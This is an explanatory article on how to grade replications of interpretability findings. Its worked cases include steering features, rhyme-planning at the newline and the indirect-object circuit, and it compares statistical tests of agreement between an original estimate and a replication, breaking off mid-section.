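# Grading whether published interpretability results replicate

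## What it means for an interpretability result to replicate

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Replication means testing a published finding again to see whether it holds. Repeating an interpretability study often gives a mixed result. The effect may reappear but be weaker, it may appear in one model but not another, or the measurements may match while the original explanation for them looks doubtful. Grading a replication means judging the original claim by such a result, using rules explicit enough that a second person would reach the same verdict.

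### What interpretability studies claim

Most of this work concerns large language models. These models cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers, called activations, represents each token. Each layer adds to that list, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. An interpretability result is a claim about these activations or the components that compute them, for instance that a certain pattern stands for a concept or that a certain component does an identifiable job. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys most of the methods behind such claims, and *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes the cross-layer transcoder.

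- A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations.
- Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from a different input and measures how the output changes, while ablation sets the activation to zero or to an average.
- A circuit is a small set of connected components that comes close to producing the model's behavior on a task without the rest of the network.
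- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each feature matches one human concept.
- A cross-layer transcoder uses a similar dictionary to imitate part of the model's computation, and lets a feature found at one layer contribute to the layers after it.
- Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model is writing, to change its behavior.

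These methods support claims of different strength. A probe can find information that the model never uses, as Zhang and colleagues stress, so a second successful probe confirms only that the information is there. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the type of the next event in a story. The probes did better in Google's open model Gemma than in OLMo, another open model (average precision of 0.754 against 0.701). But steering along the probe's direction changed the stories in OLMo and gave no comparable control in a pilot with Gemma.

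Patching, ablation and steering intervene on the network, which makes a causal claim possible, but the experimenter has more choices to make. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a position paper that calls for common standards, give the usual patching score for a component k. In words it is:

score(k) = F(corrupted prompt, with k's activation taken from the clean prompt) − F(corrupted prompt)

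The clean prompt elicits the behavior, the corrupted prompt disrupts it, and the metric F measures the output, for example as the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. Lan and colleagues point out that switching from one reasonable F to another can reverse the ranking of components. Two teams can therefore disagree about which component matters most even if neither has made a mistake.

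### Reproduction, replication and generalization test

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, ran a simple steering experiment that illustrates the vocabulary. They used Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and a publicly available sparse autoencoder. In layer 18 they picked a feature with the automatic label "mentions of coffee and related terms". Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the unaltered model wrote about margaritas and mojitos. With a steering coefficient of 2, which by their definition triples the feature's activity, it wrote about coffee instead. A coefficient of −2 had the opposite effect. The unaltered model had continued a sentence about Swedish breakfasts with Arabica coffee, but the steered model described a vague health product.

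A *reproduction* of this experiment would rerun the original code with the same model, feature, prompt and random seed to see whether it produces the coffee sentence again. A *replication* would keep the model, feature and steering strength but use newly written code and new prompts about drinks. A *generalization test* would check whether the claim holds in a setting the original did not test, such as a different model, or long stories instead of single sentences. Reproduction takes the least work, but it repeats any bug in the original code. Rewriting the code is slow but much more likely to expose the bug.

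Other fields use "reproduction" and "replication" differently, and some swap their meanings. FORRT, a network for training in open research, calls a study a reproduction if it uses the same data as the original and a replication if it uses different data (*Handbook for Reproduction and Replication Studies*, 2025). It advises doing the reproduction first, since that takes little work and shows whether a replication is worth the effort. It also accepts that a finding may fail to reproduce and still replicate.

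Ronge and colleagues call their work a replication of a 2024 study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. That study extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet and used them to steer the model. Claude 3 Sonnet is closed, so Ronge and colleagues used Llama instead, assuming that similar features arise in different models. By the definitions above, that makes their work a generalization test. The distinction matters most when a test fails, because a failure on Llama could mean either that the original claim was wrong or that Llama differs from Claude. They did reproduce the basic effect. Anthropic worded its claim for large models in general, and FORRT's handbook treats a claim without stated limits as broad, so the Llama result is evidence about the original claim, though less direct than a test on Claude would be.

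### Effect size, baseline and matched control

One sentence about coffee is only an anecdote, so grading the claim requires counting how often the model mentions coffee with and without steering. In an invented example, a team collects 200 openings about drinks and finds that the model mentions coffee in 10% of its continuations without steering and 60% with steering. The 10% is the *baseline*, the level of the outcome without the intervention. The *effect size* is the difference, 50 percentage points.

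Part of that difference may arise because any strong push on the activations, whether or not it is related to coffee, can make the model mention other drinks. A *matched control* measures this by applying a random vector of the same length. If the random vector raises mentions of coffee from 10% to 18%, the coffee direction itself accounts for 42 of the 50 points. Two papers could therefore report effects of 50 and 42 points from identical data, and a grader who compared them without checking the controls would wrongly conclude that the second effect was weaker.

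Jung and colleagues built these comparisons into their main experiment. They had OLMo write long stories under four conditions: without steering, steered toward social events (changes in the relations between characters), steered away from them, and steered with a random vector of equal strength. They generated 100 stories per condition at each of six strengths and measured the share of each story's events that were social. That share moved as intended in both directions at the two highest strengths. However, a story with no events counted as zero, and broken outputs stayed in the data, so steering strong enough to break the text could lower the social share and look like successful steering away from social events. The random vector helps detect this, but the experiment used only one, so it can't show how much the effects of random vectors vary.

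*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) addresses that problem by using five random vectors as controls, each scaled to the length of the steering vector. The adjusted effect is δ = g(v) − g(r), where g is the change a vector produces in the model's preference between answers, v is the steering vector and r is a random one. In the original answer format, the choice of random vector made little difference, and the average standardized effect stayed between 4.84 and 5.06. With the format reversed, it was about zero.

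### Prompts, seeds and models in place of participants

Much of the thinking about how to judge replications comes from psychology, where the sample is a group of people. To halve the uncertainty of an estimate, a psychologist has to recruit about four times as many participants. In interpretability, the sample consists of prompts and random seeds, and getting more of them usually means changing a number in a script. Researchers can also use the same seed for the steered and unsteered runs, which matches the runs more closely than any two human participants can be matched.

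Trials are easy to run in large numbers, and with enough prompts almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so a replication has to be judged by the size of the effect, not by significance alone. Reusing seeds can also make a second experiment look more independent than it is. Jung and colleagues included all 30 seeds from their pilot among the 100 in their main experiment, which they acknowledge is therefore not an independent replication across seeds. Testing one model on ten thousand prompts also doesn't show that a result holds for other models.

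In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what population a single model represents and finds that the field has no clear answer. His case study searched four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, with nine random seeds per size, for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that attend mainly to the previous token. Across seeds and sizes, these heads emerged at a similar point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied considerably more. A claim about when these heads appear would therefore have carried over from one model to the next much better than a claim about where they sit.

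Access is often the bigger obstacle. Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders but has not released its framework for training them. Other researchers reproduced the method with open code, but Draye and colleagues found that most open tools lacked parts needed for training at scale, such as an efficient way to split the work among processors. They built a library that supplies those parts. In AI research more broadly, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* reports an attempt to reproduce 30 highly cited studies. Eight were dropped because the necessary data or hardware was practically impossible to obtain. Of the remaining 22, six reproduced and five partially reproduced.

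Even with an open model, a replicator needs to know which layer to steer and how strongly. Ronge and colleagues found that steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text and steering in late layers tended to do little. The useful strength coefficient also varied by feature. A coefficient of 2 was enough for a coffee feature, while a feature for lists took 5 or 15 depending on the prompt. A team that has to guess the layer and coefficient may report a failure because it guessed wrong, even if the claim is true. Papers often leave such details out. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, observe that replicating a paper typically reveals underspecified details.

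### Why a yes or no loses information

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes a case that shows the problem with a yes-or-no verdict. An AI research agent had identified a circuit for predicting several tokens in a row, and an automated evaluator repeated the work. The evaluator found an overlapping circuit with a correlation score of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the original. Because the gap exceeded 8%, the evaluator recorded a reproducibility problem in all three of its runs. The flag is reasonable, since an unexplained gap may point to a fault in the original evaluation. But a plain "no" would lead readers to think the evaluator hadn't found the circuit, when it had found a similar one with a better score.

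Yes-or-no verdicts lose more information when people add them up. *Replication Studies* (2026) sorts 86 replications from outside interpretability into 41 with consistent results, 30 with partly consistent results and 15 with inconsistent ones. The success rate is 83% if the partly consistent results count as successes and 48% if they count as failures. Imprecise tests cause a similar distortion. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that a well-known set of 100 psychology replications produced about 40 successes, 30 failures and 30 inconclusive results, and that readers who heard only of the 40 took the other 60 for failures.

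An interpretability result's explanation can be partly right. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partially correct and that their methods were not comparable, so it would have been unfair to grade either paper as simply "replicated" or "failed".

Several grades are more useful than a single yes or no to someone deciding whether to build on a result, because grades can be reduced to a yes or no but can't be recovered from one. A single verdict does make the decision clearer, and FORRT's handbook describes a trade-off between cutting a continuous outcome in two and reaching a clear decision. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) warns that even a successful replication does not guarantee the original result, and that a single failure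 does not conclusively refute it.

Reaching a grade takes several steps:

1. Divide the paper into claims that a test can support or contradict one at a time.
2. Before seeing any results, write down for each claim the outcome, the control, the smallest effect that would still support it, and the rule that turns a result into a grade.
3. Rerun the original code if it is available, then run the replication.
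4. Compare the new effect with the original in direction and size, allowing for the uncertainty in both.
5. Grade each claim, with "inconclusive" available for tests too imprecise to support anything else.
6. Combine the grades into a score for the paper if readers need one, and score any forecasts that people made of the outcome.
7. Have the verdict checked by somebody who did not run the replication.

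As of October 2026, the field does not appear to have adopted a graded scale for replication. Lan and colleagues write that it has yet to establish even a standardized system for auditing experiments, and they propose continuous reviewing by the community as a way toward one. The closest scoring system within interpretability is in *Mechanist* (2026), where AI agents receive claims from 16 recent papers and design their own tests. The scores rate the agents' work, and an agent can do well by matching the original paper or by plausibly explaining why its result differs, so a high score does not mean that the claim held up. Outside the field, Clearer Thinking's *Explaining our Replicability Ratings* describes a scale already in use, which converts the number of a study's findings that replicated into stars. The grades in the following sections, from full replication to inconclusive, are illustrative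 definitions that draw on criteria from other sciences, and no body in interpretability has endorsed them.

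## Dividing a paper into claims that can be graded separately

An interpretability paper usually makes several claims, and they don't stand or fall together. Grading therefore starts with a list of what the authors assert, one testable statement to a line. Most of these statements are of three kinds:

- A measurement reports a reading taken from the network, such as a probe's accuracy at one layer.
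- A causal effect is a change in the output that follows when an experimenter alters something inside the network.
- An explanation describes how the network produces the behavior, and normally reaches beyond the cases the authors tested.

A replicator can check a measurement by taking it again, if the instrument works. Checking a causal effect requires an intervention and a matched control. Checking an explanation requires more than either, because the same measurements and effects often fit several explanations. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) proposes that researchers derive a prediction from the explanation, register it, and test it blind on held-out models. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the explanation to approximate the network's computation part by part.

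In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) made claims of all three kinds about one task, completing a rhyming couplet. A model receives a line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and writes a second line, which should end on a rhyme such as "night". Ma and Rui wanted to know whether the model chooses a rhyme before it starts the second line, and where in the network that choice is represented. One candidate is the newline token that ends the first line.

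They first used probes to predict the rhyme word from the activations. In every Gemma 3 model, a probe at the newline was more accurate than a probe at the first word of the second line, and the gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. The largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models also showed a clear gap. Then they patched the newline, replacing its activations at every layer with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme in 67% of its lines, and the 13 other models did so in 0% to 7%.

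For Llama 3.1 70B, the measurement holds because the rhyme is readable at the newline, but the causal claim fails because changing the newline doesn't change the rhyme. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline may just pick up a copy of the rhyme word's information that nothing downstream uses.

Ma and Rui explain Gemma's behavior by proposing that five attention heads carry the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the newline. When they altered only what those heads passed along that path, 57% of the lines switched rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced the newline's whole activation at the best single layer. Altering random sets of heads had no effect. However, the test used only five pairs of prompts, and Ma and Rui leave open whether the model reads the newline in ordinary writing or only after an experimenter has inserted something there. Another team could therefore confirm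 the 67% and still find the explanation wrong.

### Three claims in the rhyme-planning result

Interest in newlines goes back to Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model could end the next line with "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline, before the model began the second line. They suppressed those features and injected one for "green", at one position at a time. According to the experiment's caption, "the steering intervention only has an effect over the newline planning token".

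Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, retested the result and split it into three claims:

1. The intervention works at one position and nowhere else (the position claim).
2. That position is the newline, well before the rhyme word (the newline claim).
3. Features that represent the planned word are active there before the model writes the line (the plan claim).

The position claim describes a causal effect that could occur in a model that does no planning. If the intervention worked only at the position right before the rhyme word, it might just be pushing the model toward a word as the model chooses it. The newline claim and the plan claim make the result evidence of planning, so a replication that confirmed only the position claim could report one success out of three without confirming the main finding.

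### What held in small open models

Jacopin tested seven cells, each a combination of a small open model, an open cross-layer transcoder and a rhyme ending. In the main experiment the prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last rhyme word. He suppressed the features for the natural rhyme, injected a feature for a different one, and measured the probability that the model would write the injected word next. He repeated this at every position in the prompt and at eight strengths.

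An injected word often starts with a probability below one in a million, so a huge relative increase may change nothing that a reader could see. Jacopin therefore sorted the effects by the absolute probability P that the injected word reached:

- Behavioral: P is at least 0.1, enough for the word to compete for the model's first choice.
- Marginal: P is at least 0.001 but below 0.1.
- Logit-only: P is below 0.001, so the effect is detectable in the model's scores (logits) but not in the text it writes.

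| Model | Features in transcoder | Rhyme ending | Increase over baseline | Highest P | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 9,974,880× | 0.482 | Behavioral |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 806,260× | 0.853 | Behavioral |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 33,860× | 0.0091 | Marginal |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 157× | 0.0000045 | Logit-only |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 16.4× | 0.0000018 | Logit-only |
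| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 5.4× | 0.0000015 | Logit-only |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 3.8× | 0.0000008 | Logit-only |

The position claim held in all seven cells, since each had exactly one effective position. It was the last token of the prompt in six cells and the token before that in the seventh. But only two cells reached a probability that would change the text. The absolute probability matters because, in the third row, an increase of almost 34,000 times still left the word under 1%. That increase also depended heavily on Jacopin's choice of feature, and was 3.5 times with a different injected feature for the same rhyme.

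One prompt per cell is weak evidence, so Jacopin also reanalyzed 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected rhyme from his earlier work. These came from three transcoders, two of which also appear in the table. He counted an effect as detectable if its size at the best position was more than ten times the typical level for that pair. The effect was detectable in 247 pairs, and the best position was the last token in all of them. Only 28 pairs reached the behavioral tier. The 197 pairs without a detectable effect aren't evidence for or against the position claim, since a flat profile has no meaningful peak.

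The random controls weakened the position claim. In the three cells above the logit-only tier, Jacopin replaced the injected feature with ten random features and with ten random directions of matched strength. The random features also tended to raise the probability of their own favored words at the last token, in all ten draws on Gemma, nine on Llama and six on Qwen. The location of the effect is therefore largely generic, because almost any push has its most direct route to the output at the last token. In two cells, the size of the effect was specific to the rhyme features, which raised the probability of their words to 0.482 and 0.853, while no random feature raised its own word above 0.003. In the marginal Qwen cell, the real feature's effect was only four times that of the best random one, and Jacopin does not count that cell as evidence of a specific effect.

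### What happened at the newline

Neither the newline claim nor the plan claim held in any of Jacopin's tests. Steering at a newline left the injected word at its baseline probability in every condition. He also examined every active feature at the newlines and found that features pointing toward the upcoming rhyme were no more common there than mid-line.

However, a prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model little to plan, so testing with one could miss a planning mechanism. Jacopin therefore cut the prompt at the newline, steered the model there, and let it write the whole last line. When he injected "around" on Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with that word. A typical one was "Around the beach he soon found out", which ends on the poem's original rhyme.

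On his preregistered measure, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme group rose from 21 to 38. Some of those lines only repeated the word that steering had put at their start. When he excluded every line containing the injected word, the count fell from 17 without steering to 0 with it. This count was exploratory, but it shows that a claim about rhyme needs a measure that the injected word alone can't satisfy.

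Every test so far relied on transcoder features, which Jacopin and Anthropic found in different ways. Anthropic's researchers traced backward from a particular completion to the features that had contributed to it. Jacopin had no tool for doing that with the open transcoders on his single consumer graphics card, so he searched the transcoders for features whose output vectors pointed toward rhyming words. This search favors features that make the model write a word now, and it can miss features that represent a word planned for later. The features he suppressed were also inactive at the position where steering worked, so he was adding a second push there and never tested suppressing an active plan.

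To get around this, he ran a patching test that uses no features. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He copied the newline's full activations from one poem into the other, at every layer, and let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.12). The test was large enough to detect a switch if it happened in about 1.4% of lines. The activations did differ between the two poems, so the newline held some information about the third line's last word, but that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

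In the same project, Jacopin's earlier code read activations from the wrong point in the layer. It gave values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36 for three rhyme features at the last token of the prompt, but all three values were zero at the correct point. The causal result, a steering effect, did not depend on those readings and held after the correction.

### Why Jacopin calls it a boundary condition

Jacopin describes his result as a boundary condition on the original claim and says he doesn't use the word "refute" for anything in the paper. His models have between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters, and he estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times that size. Large models may plan a rhyme at the newline while small ones choose it at the last moment. His data fit that explanation but can't test it, because he has no large model for comparison. The patching test weakens the other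 main explanation, that the models did plan but his features missed it. It does so only for Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on the test's poems to be usable.

This caution is right. His study tests generalization, so its negative result at the newline does not affect the claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it does count against any broader claim that language models plan rhymes at the newline. Evidence from larger models does not point to a simple size threshold. Ma and Rui found that patching the newline worked in Gemma 3 27B but not in Gemma 3 12B, which fits the idea that planning needs scale. But it also failed in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. *What's the plan?* (2026), by Maar and colleagues, reports that steering at the newline changes the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Model family seems to matter at least as much as size, although the two studies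 used different interventions.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and divided planning differently. Forward planning means that an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. Backward planning means that the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it. The simplest test used the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model needs to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a". Qwen3 14B reliably chose the correct article, and suppressing its "accountant" features made that article less likely.

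The results for couplets were more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and boosted those of another rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with their ordinary rhyming accuracy of about 60%, which is good evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the second line written under steering and checked whether the remaining words made the new rhyme easier to reach. They did not, as the model reached the new rhyme about equally often from the words of its original line.

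Hanna and Ameisen studied rhyme planning in Qwen3 with transcoders that each imitated a single layer, and they conclude that even their large models seldom plan far ahead. Jacopin incorrectly calls these cross-layer transcoders and says the work reproduced rhyme planning. A reader who saw only "rhyme planning replicated in Qwen3" would assume that the model prepares its line for the rhyme, which is the part that did not replicate.

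### A score that depends on the ablation method

Even a claim with a precise number can be underspecified. The best-known example comes from testing GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and it does so about 80% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test case.

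Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained the behavior with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Broadly, some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. To see how much of the behavior the circuit accounts for, they ablated everything outside it and computed a faithfulness score:

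faithfulness = 100 × (score gap between the right and wrong names, circuit only) ÷ (the same gap, full model)

The circuit scored 87% when Wang and colleagues replaced each outside component's activation with its average over similar prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recomputed the score with other ablations. Scores were lower when they used the value from a single altered prompt instead of the average, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only the positions the circuit leaves out. Cutting individual connections between components gave higher scores, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Across the methods, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit prefers the wrong name, to above 100%.

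The order of averaging and dividing also affects the score. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.25 ÷ 2.5, or 90%. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order produced substantially higher scores.

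These differences are systematic, because each ablation tests the circuit on a slightly different task. Setting an activation to zero deletes everything in it, including the information that a name should come next. Replacing it with its average over similar prompts keeps that information and removes only the identity of the name. A circuit tested with zeros must therefore also compute that a name should come next. The gradable claim is "the circuit recovers 87% when outside components take their average values at the specified positions". A replicator who gets 40% with another ablation has not contradicted that claim, but has shown that the broader claim, "the circuit performs the task", needs a qualification.

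The score also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so "faithful on average" and "faithful on a given prompt" should be listed as separate claims. So should the claim that the circuit is unique. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, part of an online framework for judging claims about circuits, cites later work by Méloux and colleagues that found other circuits with similar faithfulness and different heads. Even if a replication reproduced the 87% exactly, it would not establish that these 26 heads are the only good account.

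### Two credible explanations of one behavior

The two contradictory papers that Lan and colleagues describe, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), study how small networks learn group operations. A group operation is a rule for combining two elements of a set into a third, such as adding hours on a clock. Wu and colleagues (2025) reconciled the two accounts under a single framework.

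Someone who reran either paper on its own might well have reproduced its measurements and graded its explanation as confirmed. Doing this for both papers would have meant grading two contradictory explanations as confirmed. Reproducing the measurements supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations would have led to different measurements.

Two explanations fit the patching results for a circuit in a small model that completes Python documentation. The circuit may track which variable name belongs to which argument, or it may copy whatever stands a fixed distance back in the text. Separating these explanations would require prompts on which they predict different outputs, and according to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, nobody has run that experiment. The framework calls such a claim "underdetermined". If the patching result and the explanation are listed as separate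 claims, a grader could give the first a high grade while leaving the second open.

### Verdict tiers instead of a score

Mechanistic Validity sorts claims about mechanisms into five tiers by strength of evidence. It borrows partly from GRADE, a system for rating evidence in medicine.

| Tier | Main evidence required | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, falsifiable claim and at least one measurement | Probe results without an intervention |
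| Causally suggestive | Ablating the mechanism changes the behavior more than ablating a random control of the same size | Most published circuits |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism alone reproduces the behavior, and ablating it has much less effect on unrelated behaviors | GPT-2's circuit for "greater than" |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism appears on new prompts or in another model size | Heads that continue repeated patterns |
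| Validated (within scope) | A complete account of every component, with a new quantitative prediction confirmed | A toy network for modular addition |

Two verdicts are outside this ladder: "underdetermined", and "disconfirmed" for claims that the evidence contradicts. A claim must meet every condition of a tier to enter it, and its weakest type of evidence limits how high it can be placed, so an impressive ablation can't make up for an unreliable measurement. New evidence can also move a claim down. Each verdict comes with the claim's strongest and weakest evidence, its scope, and the main gap between it and the next tier.

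A continuous score for a claim, such as 0.73, suggests more precision than the evidence has. It also hides differences in kind. A claim backed by one causal experiment might score 0.4 and a claim backed by five independent lines of evidence 0.8, but those scores don't show that the second claim would survive the failure of any one method. These are strong reasons not to average different kinds of evidence into one number, but they hardly apply to reporting quantities with a clear meaning, such as a probability of 0.482 or 11 lines out of 1,260. A tier label without those quantities would hide most of what Jacopin found.

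Mechanistic Validity does not allow a claim to sit between two tiers, yet it grades its own example, the indirect-object circuit, "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". The circuit falls short of the higher tier mainly because nobody had systematically tested whether ablating it also damages unrelated tasks. Naming that missing test is more informative than giving the tier.

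A tier describes all the evidence for a claim so far, whereas a replication grade compares one new test with the original. If ten teams replicated a probing result perfectly, the claim would still be "Proposed", because none of them had intervened on the network. Repeating a method doesn't raise a claim to "Triangulated" either, because that tier requires methods that could fail for different reasons.

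The framework's pages on the verdicts and the circuit's grade list no author and don't mention peer review. Its overview of the categories is marked as last updated on 16 May 2026. No journal, conference or laboratory appears to have adopted the tiers, so their authority rests only on the reasoning behind them.

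## Testing whether two results agree

For each claim on the list, a replicator has the original team's estimate of the effect and their own, and has to decide whether the two estimates agree. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is no standardized approach to measuring reproducibility. The common rules test different things and can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of estimates.

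Suppose a team steers a model toward admitting uncertainty, and the share of answers that admit it rises by 0.30 (30 percentage points) over a matched control. The standard error is 0.08, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically lands from the true value. A second team repeats the experiment with new code and more prompts and gets a rise of 0.12, with a standard error of 0.03. In the formulas below, d₁ and s₁ are the original effect and its standard error, and d₂ and s₂ are the replication's.

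### Significance in the same direction

The most common rule counts a replication as a success if its effect has the original direction and differs significantly from zero:

z = d₂ ÷ s₂ = 0.12 ÷ 0.03 = 4

Anything above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the replication passes easily. Passing establishes that there is some effect in the claimed direction, but the rule doesn't depend on the size of the original effect. Here the new effect is only 40% as large, and with a standard error of 0.005, an effect of 0.01 would also have passed.

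A small replication can cause the opposite error. If the second team had found 0.30 but with a standard error of 0.16, z would have been 1.9, and the replication would have failed under the rule even though the two estimates were identical.

Success rates under this rule need a benchmark, because tests of real effects sometimes miss significance. Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. In the well-known set of 100 psychology replications, 97 of the original results counted as significant, and *Replication Studies* reports an estimated power of 92%. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 should have replicated (97 × 0.92).

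Replicators usually calculate power from the original estimate, which is noisy and often too high. Data Colada calculates that even if all the original studies had 80% power, one in five replications that claim 80% power on this basis would have less than 50%. Vu (2023) shows that the replication rate should therefore fall short of its target even without p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result) or selective publication.

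### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Another approach is to check whether one team's estimate lies inside the other's 95% confidence interval, d ± 1.96 × s. The example fails this check in both directions. The replication's estimate of 0.12 is just below the original's interval of 0.14 to 0.46, and the original's estimate of 0.30 is well above the replication's interval of 0.06 to 0.18.

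Each version treats one of the two estimates as if it had no error. If both teams were measuring exactly the same effect with these standard errors, the original estimate would still fall outside the replication's interval 49% of the time, and the replication's estimate would fall outside the original's interval 7% of the time. A more precise replication would have a narrower interval, making the first version even harder to pass, which is a bad property for a test of agreement.

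A prediction interval fixes this by including both errors. It gives the range in which the replication should land 95% of the time if both teams are measuring the same effect:

d₁ ± 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²) = 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.13 to 0.47

The replication's 0.12 is just outside. Testing the difference between the two estimates directly gives the same answer:

z = (d₁ − d₂) ÷ √(s₁² + s₂²) = 0.18 ÷ 0.085 = 2.1

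The p-value is 0.035, so the replication's result is significantly smaller than the original's. The two calculations are the same test in different forms, so a grader who reports both has only one piece of evidence.

Imprecise studies pass this test too easily. If the standard errors had been 0.15 and 0.10, the prediction interval would have run from −0.05 to 0.65, and a replication that found no effect would have counted as agreeing. A replication inside the interval is therefore good evidence of agreement only if the interval is narrow.

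Selective publication causes the opposite problem. With a standard error of 0.08, an estimate has to exceed 0.157 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.12, every significant original result must overstate it by at least 30%, and an accurate replication will tend to find a smaller effect. A significant difference between the two results could therefore mean that the second experiment differed in some way that matters, or only that the original estimate was too high by chance.

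### The pooled estimate

A third approach combines the two estimates and tests whether the result differs from zero. Each estimate has a weight w = 1 ÷ s², so the more precise one counts for more:

pooled effect = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂) = 0.14

The replication gets 88% of the weight here. The pooled standard error is 1 ÷ √(w₁ + w₂), or 0.028, which gives a z of 5.1. If both studies are sound and measured the same effect, 0.14 is the best single estimate of it, but the difference test casts doubt on that assumption.

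The pooled estimate is a poor test of whether a result replicated because it includes the original evidence. If the replication had found an effect of exactly zero, with the same standard error as the original, the pooled effect would still have been 0.15 with a z of 2.7, and the replication would have counted as a success.

### The small-telescopes test

Simonsohn proposed a different standard in *Small telescopes* (2015). His test checks whether the replication's effect is too small for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. By convention, the threshold is the effect that the original study had 33% power to detect. An estimate reaches significance a third of the time when the true effect is 0.44 standard errors below the cutoff of 1.96, so:

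d₃₃ = (1.96 − 0.44) × s₁ = 1.52 × 0.08 = 0.122

The test then checks whether the replication's effect is significantly below that threshold:

z = (d₂ − d₃₃) ÷ s₂ = (0.12 − 0.122) ÷ 0.03 = −0.05

The test does not reject, because the one-sided cutoff is −1.645. To reject, the replication's estimate would have had to be below about 0.072. The replication was precise enough to reject about 99% of the time if the true effect were zero, but its estimate landed almost exactly on the threshold of 0.12. If the true effect is 0.12, the original study had only about a one in three chance of getting a significant result.

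The method's main advantage is that it separates replications too noisy to be informative from those that show the effect is very small. Data Colada argues that a nonsignificant replication should count as a failure only in the second case. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* describes a stricter version in which the replication must be significant and its effect large enough for the original study to have detected. A replication that meets only one condition is a mixed result at best.

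The method also keeps the required sample manageable. FORRT's *Preregistration and Registered (Replication) Reports* gives the example of an original study with 793 participants that found a correlation of −0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to −0.01. Ruling out the whole interval would take 108,218 participants, but ruling out −0.043, the effect that the original had 33% power to detect, takes far fewer. Simonsohn recommends 2.5 times the original sample, for 80% power. FORRT prefers 95% power, which takes about 4.5 times the original sample, or 3,569 participants.

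The threshold depends on how precise the original study was, not on whether an effect of that size matters. If the original study had used enough prompts to reduce its standard error to 0.01, the threshold would have been only 0.015. A replication that found 0.05, a sixth of the original effect, would have passed. This makes the test weak for interpretability, where large samples of prompts are common.

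### Testing against a smallest effect of interest

The alternative is to choose the threshold for its meaning. If S is the smallest effect that would still support the claim, the replication's effect can be compared with it directly:

z = (d₂ − S) ÷ s₂

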